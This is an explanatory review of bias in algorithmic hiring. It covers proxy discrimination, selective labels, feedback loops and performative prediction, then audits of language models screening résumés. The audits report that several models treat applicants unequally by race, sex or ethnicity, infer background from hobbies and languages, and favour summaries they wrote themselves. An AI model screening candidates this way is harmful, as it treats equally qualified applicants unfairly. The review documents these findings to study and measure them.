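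Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination more narrowly. A practice counts only if it is useful to the discriminator at least partly because of its link to the protected trait. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because it reveals a family history of cancer, so the insurer is using it as a proxy for genetic information. If the model already had applicants' genetic risks, membership would probably no longer help predict claims.

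The insurer is probably not using membership as a proxy for race, even though most of the people it harms are black. Membership would predict claims about as well if the model had applicants' race. Prince and Schwarcz assume here that factors such as income and access to health care account for any racial difference in life expectancy. A practice can therefore harm one group while working as a proxy for something else.

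To apply the test to commuting distance, we compare quit rates within each racial group. Suppose 30% of clerks who live far away quit within a year, compared with 15% of those who live nearby. If the same 15-point gap appears among both black and white clerks, distance helps predict quitting independently of race. If the gap disappears within each group, distance was only a proxy for race. The verb in the hiring example is a pure proxy by this standard, because men were hired at 20% and women at 10% whether or not they used it.

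The employer could see the same impact ratio in either case. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) warns more generally that experiments can detect unequal outcomes without establishing what causes them.

The within-group test needs data on race or sex, which an employer may not have. It also sets no limit on acceptable proxy use. The gap for distance might shrink from 15 points to 13 once the model accounts for race, and that would presumably count as proxy use under the words "at least partly". Most features that correlate with race would probably shift a little.

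More seriously, the test doesn't check whether the label is accurate. If supervisors dislike a regional accent and give lower ratings to everyone who has it, accent will predict ratings equally well among black and white employees. Accent would then pass the test for race even though it has nothing to do with the quality of anyone's work.

Prince and Schwarcz think that unintentional proxy discrimination is virtually inevitable when a prohibited trait carries predictive information that the permitted data cannot capture more directly. Removing the obvious proxies then leads the model to use less obvious ones, as deleting "women's" did in the example. Their condition also suggests a partial remedy, which is to give the model the more direct data. If race predicts turnover only because of commuting time, a proxy for race adds no predictive information once the model has commuting time.

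*Incomprehensible Discrimination* presents the dispute as an imaginary supreme court's opinion on a model that predicts a legitimate goal but also puts some people at a disadvantage. Barocas and Selbst point out that, besides keeping or dropping the predictor, an employer can change the conditions that make the prediction true, for example by offering more training or a more family-friendly workplace. If a shop lets clerks who live far away work fewer, longer shifts, distance might no longer predict who leaves.

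### Can a model be less biased than its teachers?

A model trained on biased decisions can be less biased than the people who made them. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that human inconsistency can help. When the weather or a sports result leads recruiters to choose a candidate they would normally reject, the choice serves as an accidental experiment. If the candidate succeeds, the model gets evidence against the recruiters' usual preference.

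In Cowgill's theory a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate for an interview. Candidates of the better type pass with probability p₁ and those of the weaker type with probability p₀, but the recruiter is biased towards the weaker type and picks the better one only a fraction q of the time, at most half. The records show who was interviewed and passed, and everyone else counts as a failure. The recorded success rate is therefore q × p₁ for the better type and (1 − q) × p₀ for the weaker type. The model always picks whichever type has the higher rate, so it corrects the bias only if

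q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

With pass rates of 60% and 30%, the recruiter has to choose the better type more than a third of the time.

| Recruiter picks the better type | Recorded success, better type | Recorded success, weaker type | Pass rate with recruiter | Pass rate with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 25% of the time | 15% | 22.5% | 37.5% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | 42% | 60% |

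A model trained on a perfectly consistent recruiter's decisions copies them exactly. If the recruiter is slightly inconsistent, the model does worse than the recruiter, because it removes the lucky exceptions without having learned from them. The model chooses the better type only in the bottom row, where it does so every time. Even there it underestimates the difference between the types, since the recorded rates are 24% and 18% while the true rates are 60% and 30%. Cowgill proves that the bias in the estimates disappears completely only if the recruiters chose at random.

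A larger difference in quality makes the bias easier to correct. With pass rates of 90% and 10%, the recruiter needs to pick the better type only a little more than 10% of the time. This threshold rises to 50% when the pass rates are equal, and a biased recruiter never exceeds it. This kind of learning therefore does not protect the equally skilled women in the hiring example, although the employer loses no productivity by rejecting them.

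The problem arises partly because the records count candidates as failures if they were never interviewed. If the employer trained the model only on interviewed candidates, the recorded pass rates would be 60% and 30%, as long as the recruiter had chosen enough of each type. That would work only if the recruiter's inconsistency was random, as Cowgill's theory also requires. A recruiter who made exceptions only for outstanding candidates would make the disfavoured type look better than it is.

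The theory also requires an outcome that the recruiter's bias doesn't determine. If the label is "chosen by the recruiter", then everyone chosen counts as a success, both pass rates are effectively 100%, and the threshold is again one half. Interviewers can be biased too, and Cowgill shows that if they discount the better type's successes heavily enough, no amount of inconsistency among recruiters can correct the result. With pass rates of 60% and 30%, a discount of more than half is enough.

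St George's seems to have been a poor setting for this kind of correction, because its program closely matched its selectors' decisions, which suggests that the selectors were quite consistent. Cowgill warns that close agreement with past decisions can be a bad sign, because a model that copies a consistent bias will fit the records better than one that corrects an inconsistent bias. He suggests that experts' decisions may also be worse training data than novices' if the experts' prejudices are more consistent.

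His argument changes what counts as evidence of harm. A negative weight on a feature does not prove that the model hurts people who have it, because the recruiters it replaces may have penalised them more. A model that marked down applications containing the word "women's" might still select more women than the recruiters did. The relevant comparison is between the people the model would choose and the people the recruiters would choose. Cowgill (2020) made this comparison in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, using a field experiment with software engineers.

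How often the condition holds is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by trait. Cowgill thinks that recruiters may judge university subjects or grades inconsistently enough for a model to correct their mistakes, but that bias about race or gender may be too entrenched and consistent for a model to correct.

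## Theory: how a model's choices shape its next training data

Cowgill's theory covers a single round of learning. If the employer retrains the model every year, the second model's mistakes may depend on whom the first one turned away.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

*Selective labels* are outcomes known only for the people who were selected. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. Employers likewise don't learn how the applicants they reject would have performed. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that this also makes it hard to test a replacement for a selection system, because the test data come from the system it would replace.

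Suppose applicants from groups A and B both succeed in the job half the time. The employer's records show 100 successes among 200 hires from A and 4 among 10 from B, so it estimates success rates of 0.50 and 0.40. A model that always picks the group with the higher estimate will hire only from A. The estimate for A becomes more precise with new hires, while the estimate for B stays at 0.40 because no one from B is hired.

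This can happen without any prejudice or much bad luck. If the true success rate is one half, ten hires will produce four or fewer successes about 38% of the time. If six of the ten had succeeded instead, the model would have kept hiring from B, and the new results would have pulled its estimate down towards 0.50. But when an underestimate stops the model from hiring from B, no new results come in to correct it.

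One solution is to raise each group's estimated success rate by an amount that grows with its uncertainty. The standard error of a success rate p after n hires is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.035 for A and 0.155 for B. Adding one standard error to each estimate gives 0.535 for A and 0.555 for B, so the model selects from B. This is a simple form of *exploration*, which means deliberately selecting some applicants whose predicted outcomes are uncertain, in order to learn from the results.

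But with a margin of only one standard error, a single failure can end the trial of B. If the next hire from B fails, B's record becomes 4 in 11, its total drops to 0.509, and the model goes back to A. If A's hires keep succeeding half the time, the model won't try B again until the records contain about 3,300 people from A. With a margin of two standard errors, it would take three failures in a row to end the trial.

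Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, studied a fuller version of this problem. In their model, employers arrive one after another. Each uses a shared record of past hires to predict applicants' skill, then hires the applicant with the highest prediction. The two groups are equally skilled, but employers fit a separate formula to each, since the same reference or grade may mean different things in different groups. They call it *perpetual underestimation* when, after an initial period, no employer ever hires from one group again.

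Whether group B stays shut out depends on who applies. If each employer sees one applicant from each group, and applicants vary enough, the one from A will sometimes be so weak that the one from B is hired despite being underrated. Employers then learn more about B, and the average loss from their mistakes shrinks towards zero. But if one applicant from B competes with many from A, at least one of them will nearly always look better, and there is a substantial chance that B stays shut out. For a sequence of 1,000 employers, the proof requires only ten applicants from A for each one from B. Komiyama and Noda show that a subsidy based on uncertainty can prevent this, and that it can end once employers have enough data. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) examines the same idea using real job applications.

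### Jobs that reveal only failures

The kind of job also affects how quickly an employer corrects a mistake. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of economic theory, describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which an employer chooses between two workers it considers almost equally likely to be good, for example with a 51% chance for worker A and a 50% chance for worker B.

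In a research job, most news about a worker is good, such as a published paper. The employer tries A first and becomes slightly less confident in A each day that A publishes nothing. The employer's estimate of the chance that A is good soon falls to 50%, after which the employer treats A and B alike. In a night watch job, nearly all news is bad, such as a burglary, so every quiet night makes the employer more confident in A. In the model, a good guard never has a burglary, so if A is good, B never gets the job. A one-point difference at the start therefore shuts B out at least 51% of the time.

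Employers often have little direct evidence of honesty, because a cashier who steals may be caught but an honest one does nothing that would be recorded. An employer that fills positions of trust only with the kind of people it already trusts can therefore go for years without finding out that others would have been just as honest.

Some economists replied to such arguments that competition should eliminate false beliefs, because employers who hold them will hire worse staff. McCrate (2006), in *Why Racial Stereotyping Doesn't Just Go Away*, argues that this is particularly unlikely for beliefs about honesty and work ethic. An employer that uses an honesty test cannot easily check whether its staff would have been equally honest without it, and has no further contact with most of the applicants it rejects. In interviews with Chicago employers in the early 1990s, 37.7% ranked black workers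 last for work ethic, while 51.4% saw no difference or would not give a straightforward ranking. McCrate knew of no rigorous evidence that the first group was right. Surveys in the 1920s had found similarly varied opinions, so competition had not produced agreement in 70 years.

### When selective labels help the rejected group

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that selective labels can help rather than hurt the people an employer has rejected if managers base decisions partly on information the model lacks.

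Suppose equal numbers of men and women have the same résumé, and a third of each sex give a strong interview, a third an average one and a third a weak one. A manager who is biased against women demands a strong interview from them but accepts an average one from men.

| Interview | Would succeed | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% | Hired | Hired |
| Average | 50% | Hired | Rejected |
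| Weak | 30% | Rejected | Rejected |

Hired men succeed 60% of the time and hired women 70%. A model given the résumé and the applicant's sex, but not the interview, will rank women above men, although the two groups are equally able. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. In their analysis, the more biased the manager, the more the model favours the group the manager dislikes.

As in Cowgill's theory, the result depends heavily on the label. A model reproduces the manager's bias if it predicts "hired" or if it is trained on records that count everyone rejected as a failure. Those records would show success rates of 40% for men and 23% for women. Rambachan and Roth also assume that nobody's prejudice affects the recorded outcome, so their result can't be relied on where the same manager later writes the appraisals.

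Bias reversal is compatible with the A and B example because the two have different causes. Group B loses out because ten hires are too few for a reliable estimate. The women benefit because the manager selected them more strictly, and they would still benefit if there were a million hires. Retraining would probably erode their advantage, because if the model starts hiring women with this résumé without an interview, half of them will succeed and their average success rate will fall.

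### Five feedback loops

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the loops into five types by which part of the process a decision changes. The A and B example is a *model loop*, in which decisions determine whose outcomes enter the training data.

In a *sampling loop*, decisions change who applies. If a company turns down most of its female applicants, other women may hear about it and not apply. In a simulation of an online platform by Pagan and colleagues, users left if they got no recommendation, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. One group began with 504 of the 1,000 users and had 89 after 10,000 steps.

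In an *outcome loop*, a decision changes the result before anyone records it. Pagan and colleagues use the example of a bank that charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. An employer might watch low-scoring recruits more closely. Suppose 20 of its 500 low scorers and 20 of its 500 high scorers break a rule. If managers catch half of the low-scoring offenders and a fifth of the high-scoring ones, the records will show ten low-scoring offenders and four high-scoring ones. The next model will learn that a low score predicts misconduct, even though both groups broke the rule at the same rate.

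In an *individual loop*, the decision changes the person. A graduate who gets the traineeship learns the trade, while one who is rejected may get out of practice. In a *feature loop*, the decision changes only the information that the next model uses. Under the weights in the earlier example, each year of experience adds 0.3 to z. If two applicants both score 0.50 and only one gets a job, three years later the one who was hired will score 0.71 and the other will still score 0.50. If she learned nothing in those years, her higher score comes entirely from the first decision.

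Feature loops can also make a model fairer. In another simulation, the system at first underestimated one group's interest in an item, but the error disappeared as it collected accurate data on what those users clicked. Similarly, a good employment record could make up for an unfair school reference if an employer gives the applicant a first job.

People may also change on purpose to get a better decision, which Pagan and colleagues call an *adversarial* loop. An applicant who studies accountancy because a model rewards it becomes more qualified, but one who only adds the right words to her résumé does not.

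Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found evidence that people adapt in this way. They ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Most of the studies compared people who expected an AI to assess them with people who expected a human. In one, participants rated their approach to a task as more analytical when they expected an AI (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale), apparently because they believed that AI values analysis over intuition, although nobody had told them what the AI rewarded. If everyone shifts by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but in one study the effect was stronger among younger people. The studies measured people's reactions but did not retrain a model on the results.

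Feedback loops can also form through the people who judge candidates. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025), for example, models past hires as members of a growing hiring committee.

### Why a stable model can still be a bad one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. Write θ for a model's weights and D(θ) for the features and outcomes that result when an employer uses that model. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if

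θ* = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ*)

In other words, if the employer uses the model, collects the results and retrains, it gets the same model back.

One of their examples, a biased coin, can be adapted to hiring. Suppose half of a company's trainees led a student society. Without a model, 60% of those who did would succeed, compared with 40% of the others. Now suppose managers see a model's predictions and give more coaching to trainees with high scores. The real success rate rises by 0.3 percentage points for every point a prediction is above 50%, and falls by 0.3 for every point below.

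The first model, trained on the old records, predicts rates of 60% and 40%. The coaching changes the real rates to 63% and 37%. Retraining the model on those results moves the rates to 63.9% and 36.1%, and with further retraining they settle at about 64.3% and 35.7%. The predictions then match the real rates, and retraining no longer changes the model.

It would pass an ordinary validity check, but the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to nearly 29, entirely because of how managers used the scores. The employer could not tell from the new records that the trainees who never led a society could have done better with more coaching.

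Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable models from *performatively optimal* ones, which have the lowest error once their own effects are counted. In this example, the optimal model's predictions are even more extreme than the stable model's. It predicts 75% and 25%, although the actual rates would be 67.5% and 32.5%. Its average error is lower because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, and the company gets no more successful trainees overall.

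Predictions can also prevent what they predict. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw treatment with a forecast of readmission that leads a hospital to arrange extra care. If a manager responds to a warning that a clerk will quit by giving her better shifts, she may stay. The next model may underestimate the risk for clerks like her who don't get better shifts.

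### Beliefs that make themselves true

A stable model can also be bad when applicants respond to what employers expect. In the best-known account, Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), workers decide whether to pay for training, and employers see only an imperfect sign of whether they did.

Suppose that in each of two groups, training costs nothing for 20% of people and less than £6,000 for 60%. A good job is worth an extra £10,000. Trained people pass the employer's test 90% of the time and untrained people 30%, and the employer hires anyone who is more likely than not to be trained.

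If the employer believes that 60% of a group is trained, it infers that a member who passes the test has an 82% chance of being trained, and hires them. Training raises the chance of passing by 60 percentage points, so it is worth £6,000, and 60% of the group trains. If the employer believes that only 20% of the other group is trained, it infers that a member who passes has a 43% chance of being trained, and hires nobody from that group. Training is then worth nothing to the group's members, so only the 20% who can get it free train.

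Both beliefs are correct, even though the groups started identical. This differs from the A and B example, where the employer's estimate was wrong. If the employer hired a few people from the second group at random, it would find that 20% were trained, just as it expected. For that rate to rise, people in the group would need to expect training to pay off, and employers would need to keep hiring from the group long enough to justify that expectation.

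### One vendor, many employers

*Monoculture* means that many employers rely on the same or very similar models. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) suggests that variety is useful because someone rejected by one decision-maker might have been accepted by another, whose records help fill the gap in the data. If every employer buys the same model, that variety disappears. Someone the model underrates may not get a job anywhere, so no employer has evidence that the model was wrong.

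Suppose ten employers each have a separate record of ten hires from B and estimate A's success rate at 0.50. Each has a 38% chance of underestimating B. If their records are independent, the chance that all ten do so is about 1 in 17,000. If a vendor instead builds one model from a single record of ten hires and sells it to all ten employers, that chance is 38%. On average, the same share of employers shuts B out in both cases, but with separate models, applicants from B can nearly always find an employer that will consider them.

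A vendor could instead pool all 100 hires, which would cut the standard error for B from about 16 points to five. Komiyama and Noda note that if employers shared information about only some workers, learning would be slower and underestimation worse. Pooling data therefore helps, but it is dangerous for every employer to make the same decision from it, particularly if no one explores. Bommasani and colleagues used the pymetrics data to examine how often this leads several employers to reject the same person.

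### Does bias grow by itself?

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) claims that biased outputs influence people's decisions, those decisions end up in the next model's training data, and each new model is therefore more distorted than the last. The article cites research on individual steps, including experiments in which people adopted a model's preferences. Even if every step occurs, the distortion does not necessarily keep growing.

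In the coaching example, each round of retraining adds only 30% as much to the gap as the round before, so the gap levels off. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1

where ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β is how strongly the training responds to a change in the data, and γ is how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from their best values. Weak feedback therefore settles down. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that there is no such guarantee if the conditions fail. Even then the results needn't be chaotic. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes recent work showing that, with suitable learning methods, choosing at random among the successive models is approximately stable however the population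 responds.

These results assume that the employer sees every applicant's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops that assumption and shows that retraining only on accepted applicants can turn a tiny preference into an extreme one. In its artificial example, translated to hiring, every applicant would succeed, 10% of them have some feature, and the model has a single weight for that feature. With full data the weight would be zero. But if it starts even slightly above zero, the employer hires only people with the feature, sees all of them succeed, and retrains the model to the largest weight allowed. This happens without applicants changing in response to the model.

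Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming the worst about rejected applicants' outcomes, within limits the employer can justify. They prove that this keeps the model within a bounded distance of the one that full data would produce. In their lending experiments, the method performed nearly as well as training on full data.

So the theory gives much stronger support to the claim that errors can persist than to the claim that they always grow. Pagan and colleagues point out that there is no model loop if new training data arrive regardless of the decision. A professional exam that both hired and rejected applicants take would provide such data, as long as passing it is a reasonable measure of success. A more varied pool of applicants also helps, as Komiyama and Noda describe, because it occasionally includes someone from B whom even a biased model will choose.

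Random selection works too, but it can be very slow for a small group. Suppose an employer hires 200 people a year and fills ten of those places at random. If a fifth of applicants come from group B, the employer will hire about two of them a year this way and need 50 years to collect 100 outcomes. Choosing more of the trial hires from B would be much faster.

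## Experiments with language models that read résumés

An employer may need years of hiring to find out which applicants its model underrates, but researchers can find some of the patterns in a model's ratings much faster by testing it on invented applicants. Most recent experiments of this kind test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can read a résumé and a job advert and give a recommendation or a score.

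### Pairs of identical applicants

The method comes from labour economics. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces it to a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names typical of white Americans got 50% more callbacks than those with names typical of black Americans. A larger experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, with about 83,000 applications to 108 big companies, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

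The two résumés in a pair describe the same qualifications and differ in one signal, so a consistent difference in treatment must come from that signal. The signal can be something other than a name, and *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) changes only how much trust in AI a candidate expresses.

When a model answers yes or no, only the pairs with different answers affect the result:

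gap = (pairs where only the white-named applicant gets a yes − pairs where only the black-named applicant does) / all pairs

Gao and his co-authors gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of applicants, each with one white-named and one black-named applicant. In 953 pairs only the white-named applicant got a yes, and in 443 only the black-named applicant did, a gap of 2.12 percentage points (510 of 24,024 pairs). In the other 94% of pairs, the model gave both applicants the same answer. If race made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should divide roughly evenly, and chance would almost never produce a division as uneven as 953 to 443.

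A single changed answer is weak evidence of a demographic effect, because a model may react to any small edit. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) therefore compare demographic effects with a "noise floor", which is how much the results change when the researchers substitute names or add typing errors.

### Where a general model's preferences come from

An employer that buys access to a general language model has not trained it on data about its own staff, so the model can't have learned which of that employer's trainees succeeded. The developer first trains the model to predict text from a vast collection, much of it from the internet. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues note in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) that models pick up prejudices and stereotypes from such text. The developer then trains the model to give helpful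 and acceptable answers, and this post-training may weaken a prejudice or overcorrect it.

The employer supplies only its instructions and the job advert. It could also train the model further on its own hiring records, which would bring back all the problems with labels, but the audits described here used general models without this extra training.

### When only the name changes

Gao and his co-authors used 6,006 real adverts for entry-level American jobs, with four pairs of applicants for each. They told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points in favour of white names was slightly larger than the gap Kline and colleagues found among human employers.

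Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results were no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models at once. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected an old bias and then moved closer to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that account. They favoured white names by 2.12 points in 2023, favoured black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. But the experiment didn't vary post-training, and it included only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence about that generation.

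The importance of these gaps depends on the callback rate. A three-percentage-point gap gives an impact ratio of 0.94 if the favoured group's callback rate is 50%, but 0.70 if it is 10%.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest racial gap and the most arbitrary answers. It gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Based on the size of the gap, roughly 2,180 of these decisions favored the black-named applicant and 1,460 the white-named one, so most of them cancelled out between the races, even though those applicants still got different answers because of their names.

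### Résumés without names

Many employers remove names before screening. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested whether this hides an applicant's background. They generated a neutral résumé for each of 100 job adverts in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. One version might mention Tamil and temple food distribution, another Mandarin and a robotics club. Including the originals, they had 4,100 résumés.

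Researchers asked models to guess each applicant's ethnicity and sex and scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly assigns others to it. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for sex. Human volunteers did about as well, so a recruiter could also have picked up the clues to ethnicity and sex.

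Languages were almost enough on their own to reveal ethnicity, while inferring sex took several clues. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.474 for sex when it saw only languages, 0.774 once it also saw activities, 0.861 with volunteering added and 0.980 with hobbies added. This is another example of redundant encoding, since each added clue revealed more about the missing attribute.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, asked whether removing the language field would solve the problem. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all, with English as the only language listed. The versions differed only in a passage about community involvement, activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or none. On average, the models they evaluated guessed the background correctly 75.7% of the time.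 Every model was right every time when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%.

An employer would therefore have to cut whole passages from a résumé to hide an applicant's background, and some of those passages may be relevant to the job. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a robotics club might reasonably count in an applicant's favour. To check for this, they changed only the stated language, for jobs that did not require a particular language. The Chinese-associated version still won most often in all four models they tested.

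### Why the audits disagree

A model may be able to guess an applicant's background without using that guess to assess the applicant. Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each altered résumé with the neutral original and, separately, score every résumé out of 100. Chinese men ranked highest on average in both tests. Caucasian applicants also did well, while Indian and Malay applicants tended to rank lowest.

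The differences between groups were modest, however. In the head-to-head test, the best and worst of the eight groups were 6.5 percentage points apart on average. Chance alone would produce some gap, but it doesn't explain why the models agreed moderately to strongly on the order of the groups. Asking models to give reasons did not reliably narrow the gap, and slightly increased it on average.

When Chen and Xiao asked language models to score résumés out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points. But when they forced the models to choose between two résumés, the models selected minority applicants at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants. Once they allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of comparisons a tie. Chen and Xiao conclude that the forced choice produced the apparent bias, partly because models tended to pick whichever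 résumé came first.

That explanation may be incomplete. If the researchers showed each pair in both orders, as they did when comparing altered résumés with originals, a tendency to pick the first résumé would help both groups equally. Forced choices are also common in hiring, because an employer with one interview place left has to choose between candidates. A preference too weak to show when ties are allowed could still decide who gets that place.

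*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite preference when models compared black and white American applicants. When awards or memberships revealed the race and sex of two equally qualified applicants, models wrongly picked the white man at a rate of 0.14, compared with an average of 0.24 for the other groups. GPT-5 showed negligible differences when it had to choose.

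Other work still finds bias in favour of white applicants. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports a simulation in which some systems discriminated substantially by race and sex, especially against black men. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test of three embedding models, which turn a résumé and an advert into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are. When white and black men competed, white men made up about 83% of the tenth of résumés closest to the advert.

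Post-training that teaches a chatbot to answer fairly may have little effect on a program that only measures how close a résumé is to a job advert. The résumés of black candidates also named a "Black Student Union" or similar group, while those of white candidates had just "Student Union", and the extra word may have moved the résumé further from the advert.

Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring software company Eightfold, compared its product with nine general models on roughly 10,000 applications from real applicants instead of pairs. The general models' lowest impact ratios by race ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, compared with 0.957 for Eightfold's product. But real applicants differ in qualifications, so a low ratio doesn't isolate the effect of race. White applicants also didn't always do best. GPT-4o passed 76.6% of Asian applicants, 68.5% of white applicants and 65.9% of black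 applicants, which made the ratio of the black pass rate to the white pass rate 0.96.

| Audit | What the models did | What differed between applicants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answered yes or no | Names | White names favoured in the one 2023 model; black names favoured, or no clear gap, in later ones |
| Castleman and colleagues | Chose between equals | Names, awards, memberships | White men chosen least |
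| Tan and colleagues | Compared and scored | Languages, activities, hobbies | Chinese men ranked highest, Indian and Malay applicants lowest |
| Chen and Xiao | Compared and scored | Prose about community and interests | Large gap under forced choice, almost none in scores |
| Wilson and colleagues | Measured closeness to the advert | Names and organisations | White men favoured |
| Anzenberg and colleagues | Scored real applicants | Everything, including qualifications | Unequal pass rates, with Asian applicants highest in GPT-4o |

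These results may differ partly because developers, who have strong reasons to correct bias between black and white Americans, have paid less attention to Tamil speakers in Singapore. The results also depend on the measure. Tan and colleagues counted how often each group got the top score for a job, so a one-point difference could decide the outcome even though it would barely change an average score. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that language models are biased against minorities, or that newer models have fixed the problem. An employer would have to test its own model, with its own instructions and applicants, to know which way it is biased.

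### Whether the models pick the better candidate

A screener that chose at random could treat every group equally, so Castleman and colleagues also tested whether models chose the better candidate. They used 186 job adverts to generate résumés that met the required qualifications, then added preferred qualifications to some copies and removed required ones from others. The better candidate in each pair had all the other's qualifications plus one, two or three more relevant ones. Models could choose either candidate or neither.

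The table covers four of the nine models and gives the share of pairs in which each chose correctly. The first figure in each cell is for résumés written by Claude, and the second is for those written by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 99%, 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 98%, 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50%, 59% | 86%, 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44%, 50% | 76%, 88% |

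The median model chose neither candidate in 93% of its mistakes and the weaker one in only 7%. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, choosing the weaker candidate in 65% of its mistakes. Larger and newer models generally did better. But accuracy fell by an average of nine points on real résumés from an online forum. Many applicants in a competitive field also probably differ by only one qualification.

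This kind of accuracy shows that a model can recognise the qualifications an advert asks for, which is useful even if the advert asks for the wrong things. Unlike a validity coefficient, it doesn't show whether the people the model picks will do the job well.

The wording of a résumé can also change the decision. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested résumés for 102 invented candidates that were rewritten without changing the facts. The rewrites turned bullet points into paragraphs, added padding, polished the prose or introduced errors like those software makes when extracting text from a document. Small open models changed between 28.5% and 45.6% of their decisions about which of two candidates was better. Some of those changes corrected an earlier mistake, but a candidate's success still depended partly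 on presentation.

### Models that prefer their own writing

Many applicants now use a language model to write their résumés, and the employer may use the same model to read them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether this gives those applicants an advantage. The researchers took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools became common and removed the summary paragraph from each. Language models then wrote new summaries from the rest of the résumé. Each model compared its own summary with a human-written one for the same person and picked the stronger.

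Xu and his co-authors define self-preference as the share of pairs in which the model picks its own summary minus the share in which it picks the other. A value of 82% means the model chose its own version 91 times in 100 and the human one nine times. Eight of the nine models they tested preferred their own summaries, by 26 to 98 points.

Perhaps the models simply wrote better summaries. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that compared the two summaries in each pair and adjusted for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and how closely each matched the rest of the résumé. If β is the remaining weight for being the model's own work, then

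self-preference = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

A weight of about 2.3 gives 82%, the figure for GPT-4o. After this adjustment, the larger models still had values from 67% to 82%, while one small model fell to 11.6%. As a further check, 18 people judged 30 pairs each without knowing who had written each summary. All three models in this comparison consistently chose their own summaries over human ones, even when the human judges preferred the human version.

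The results were much less consistent when models compared their own summaries with another model's. GPT-4o favored DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 points before any adjustment for quality. Measured against the human judges' choices, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over the other models'. Much of the "self-preference" may therefore be a preference for the kind of prose that language models in general produce.

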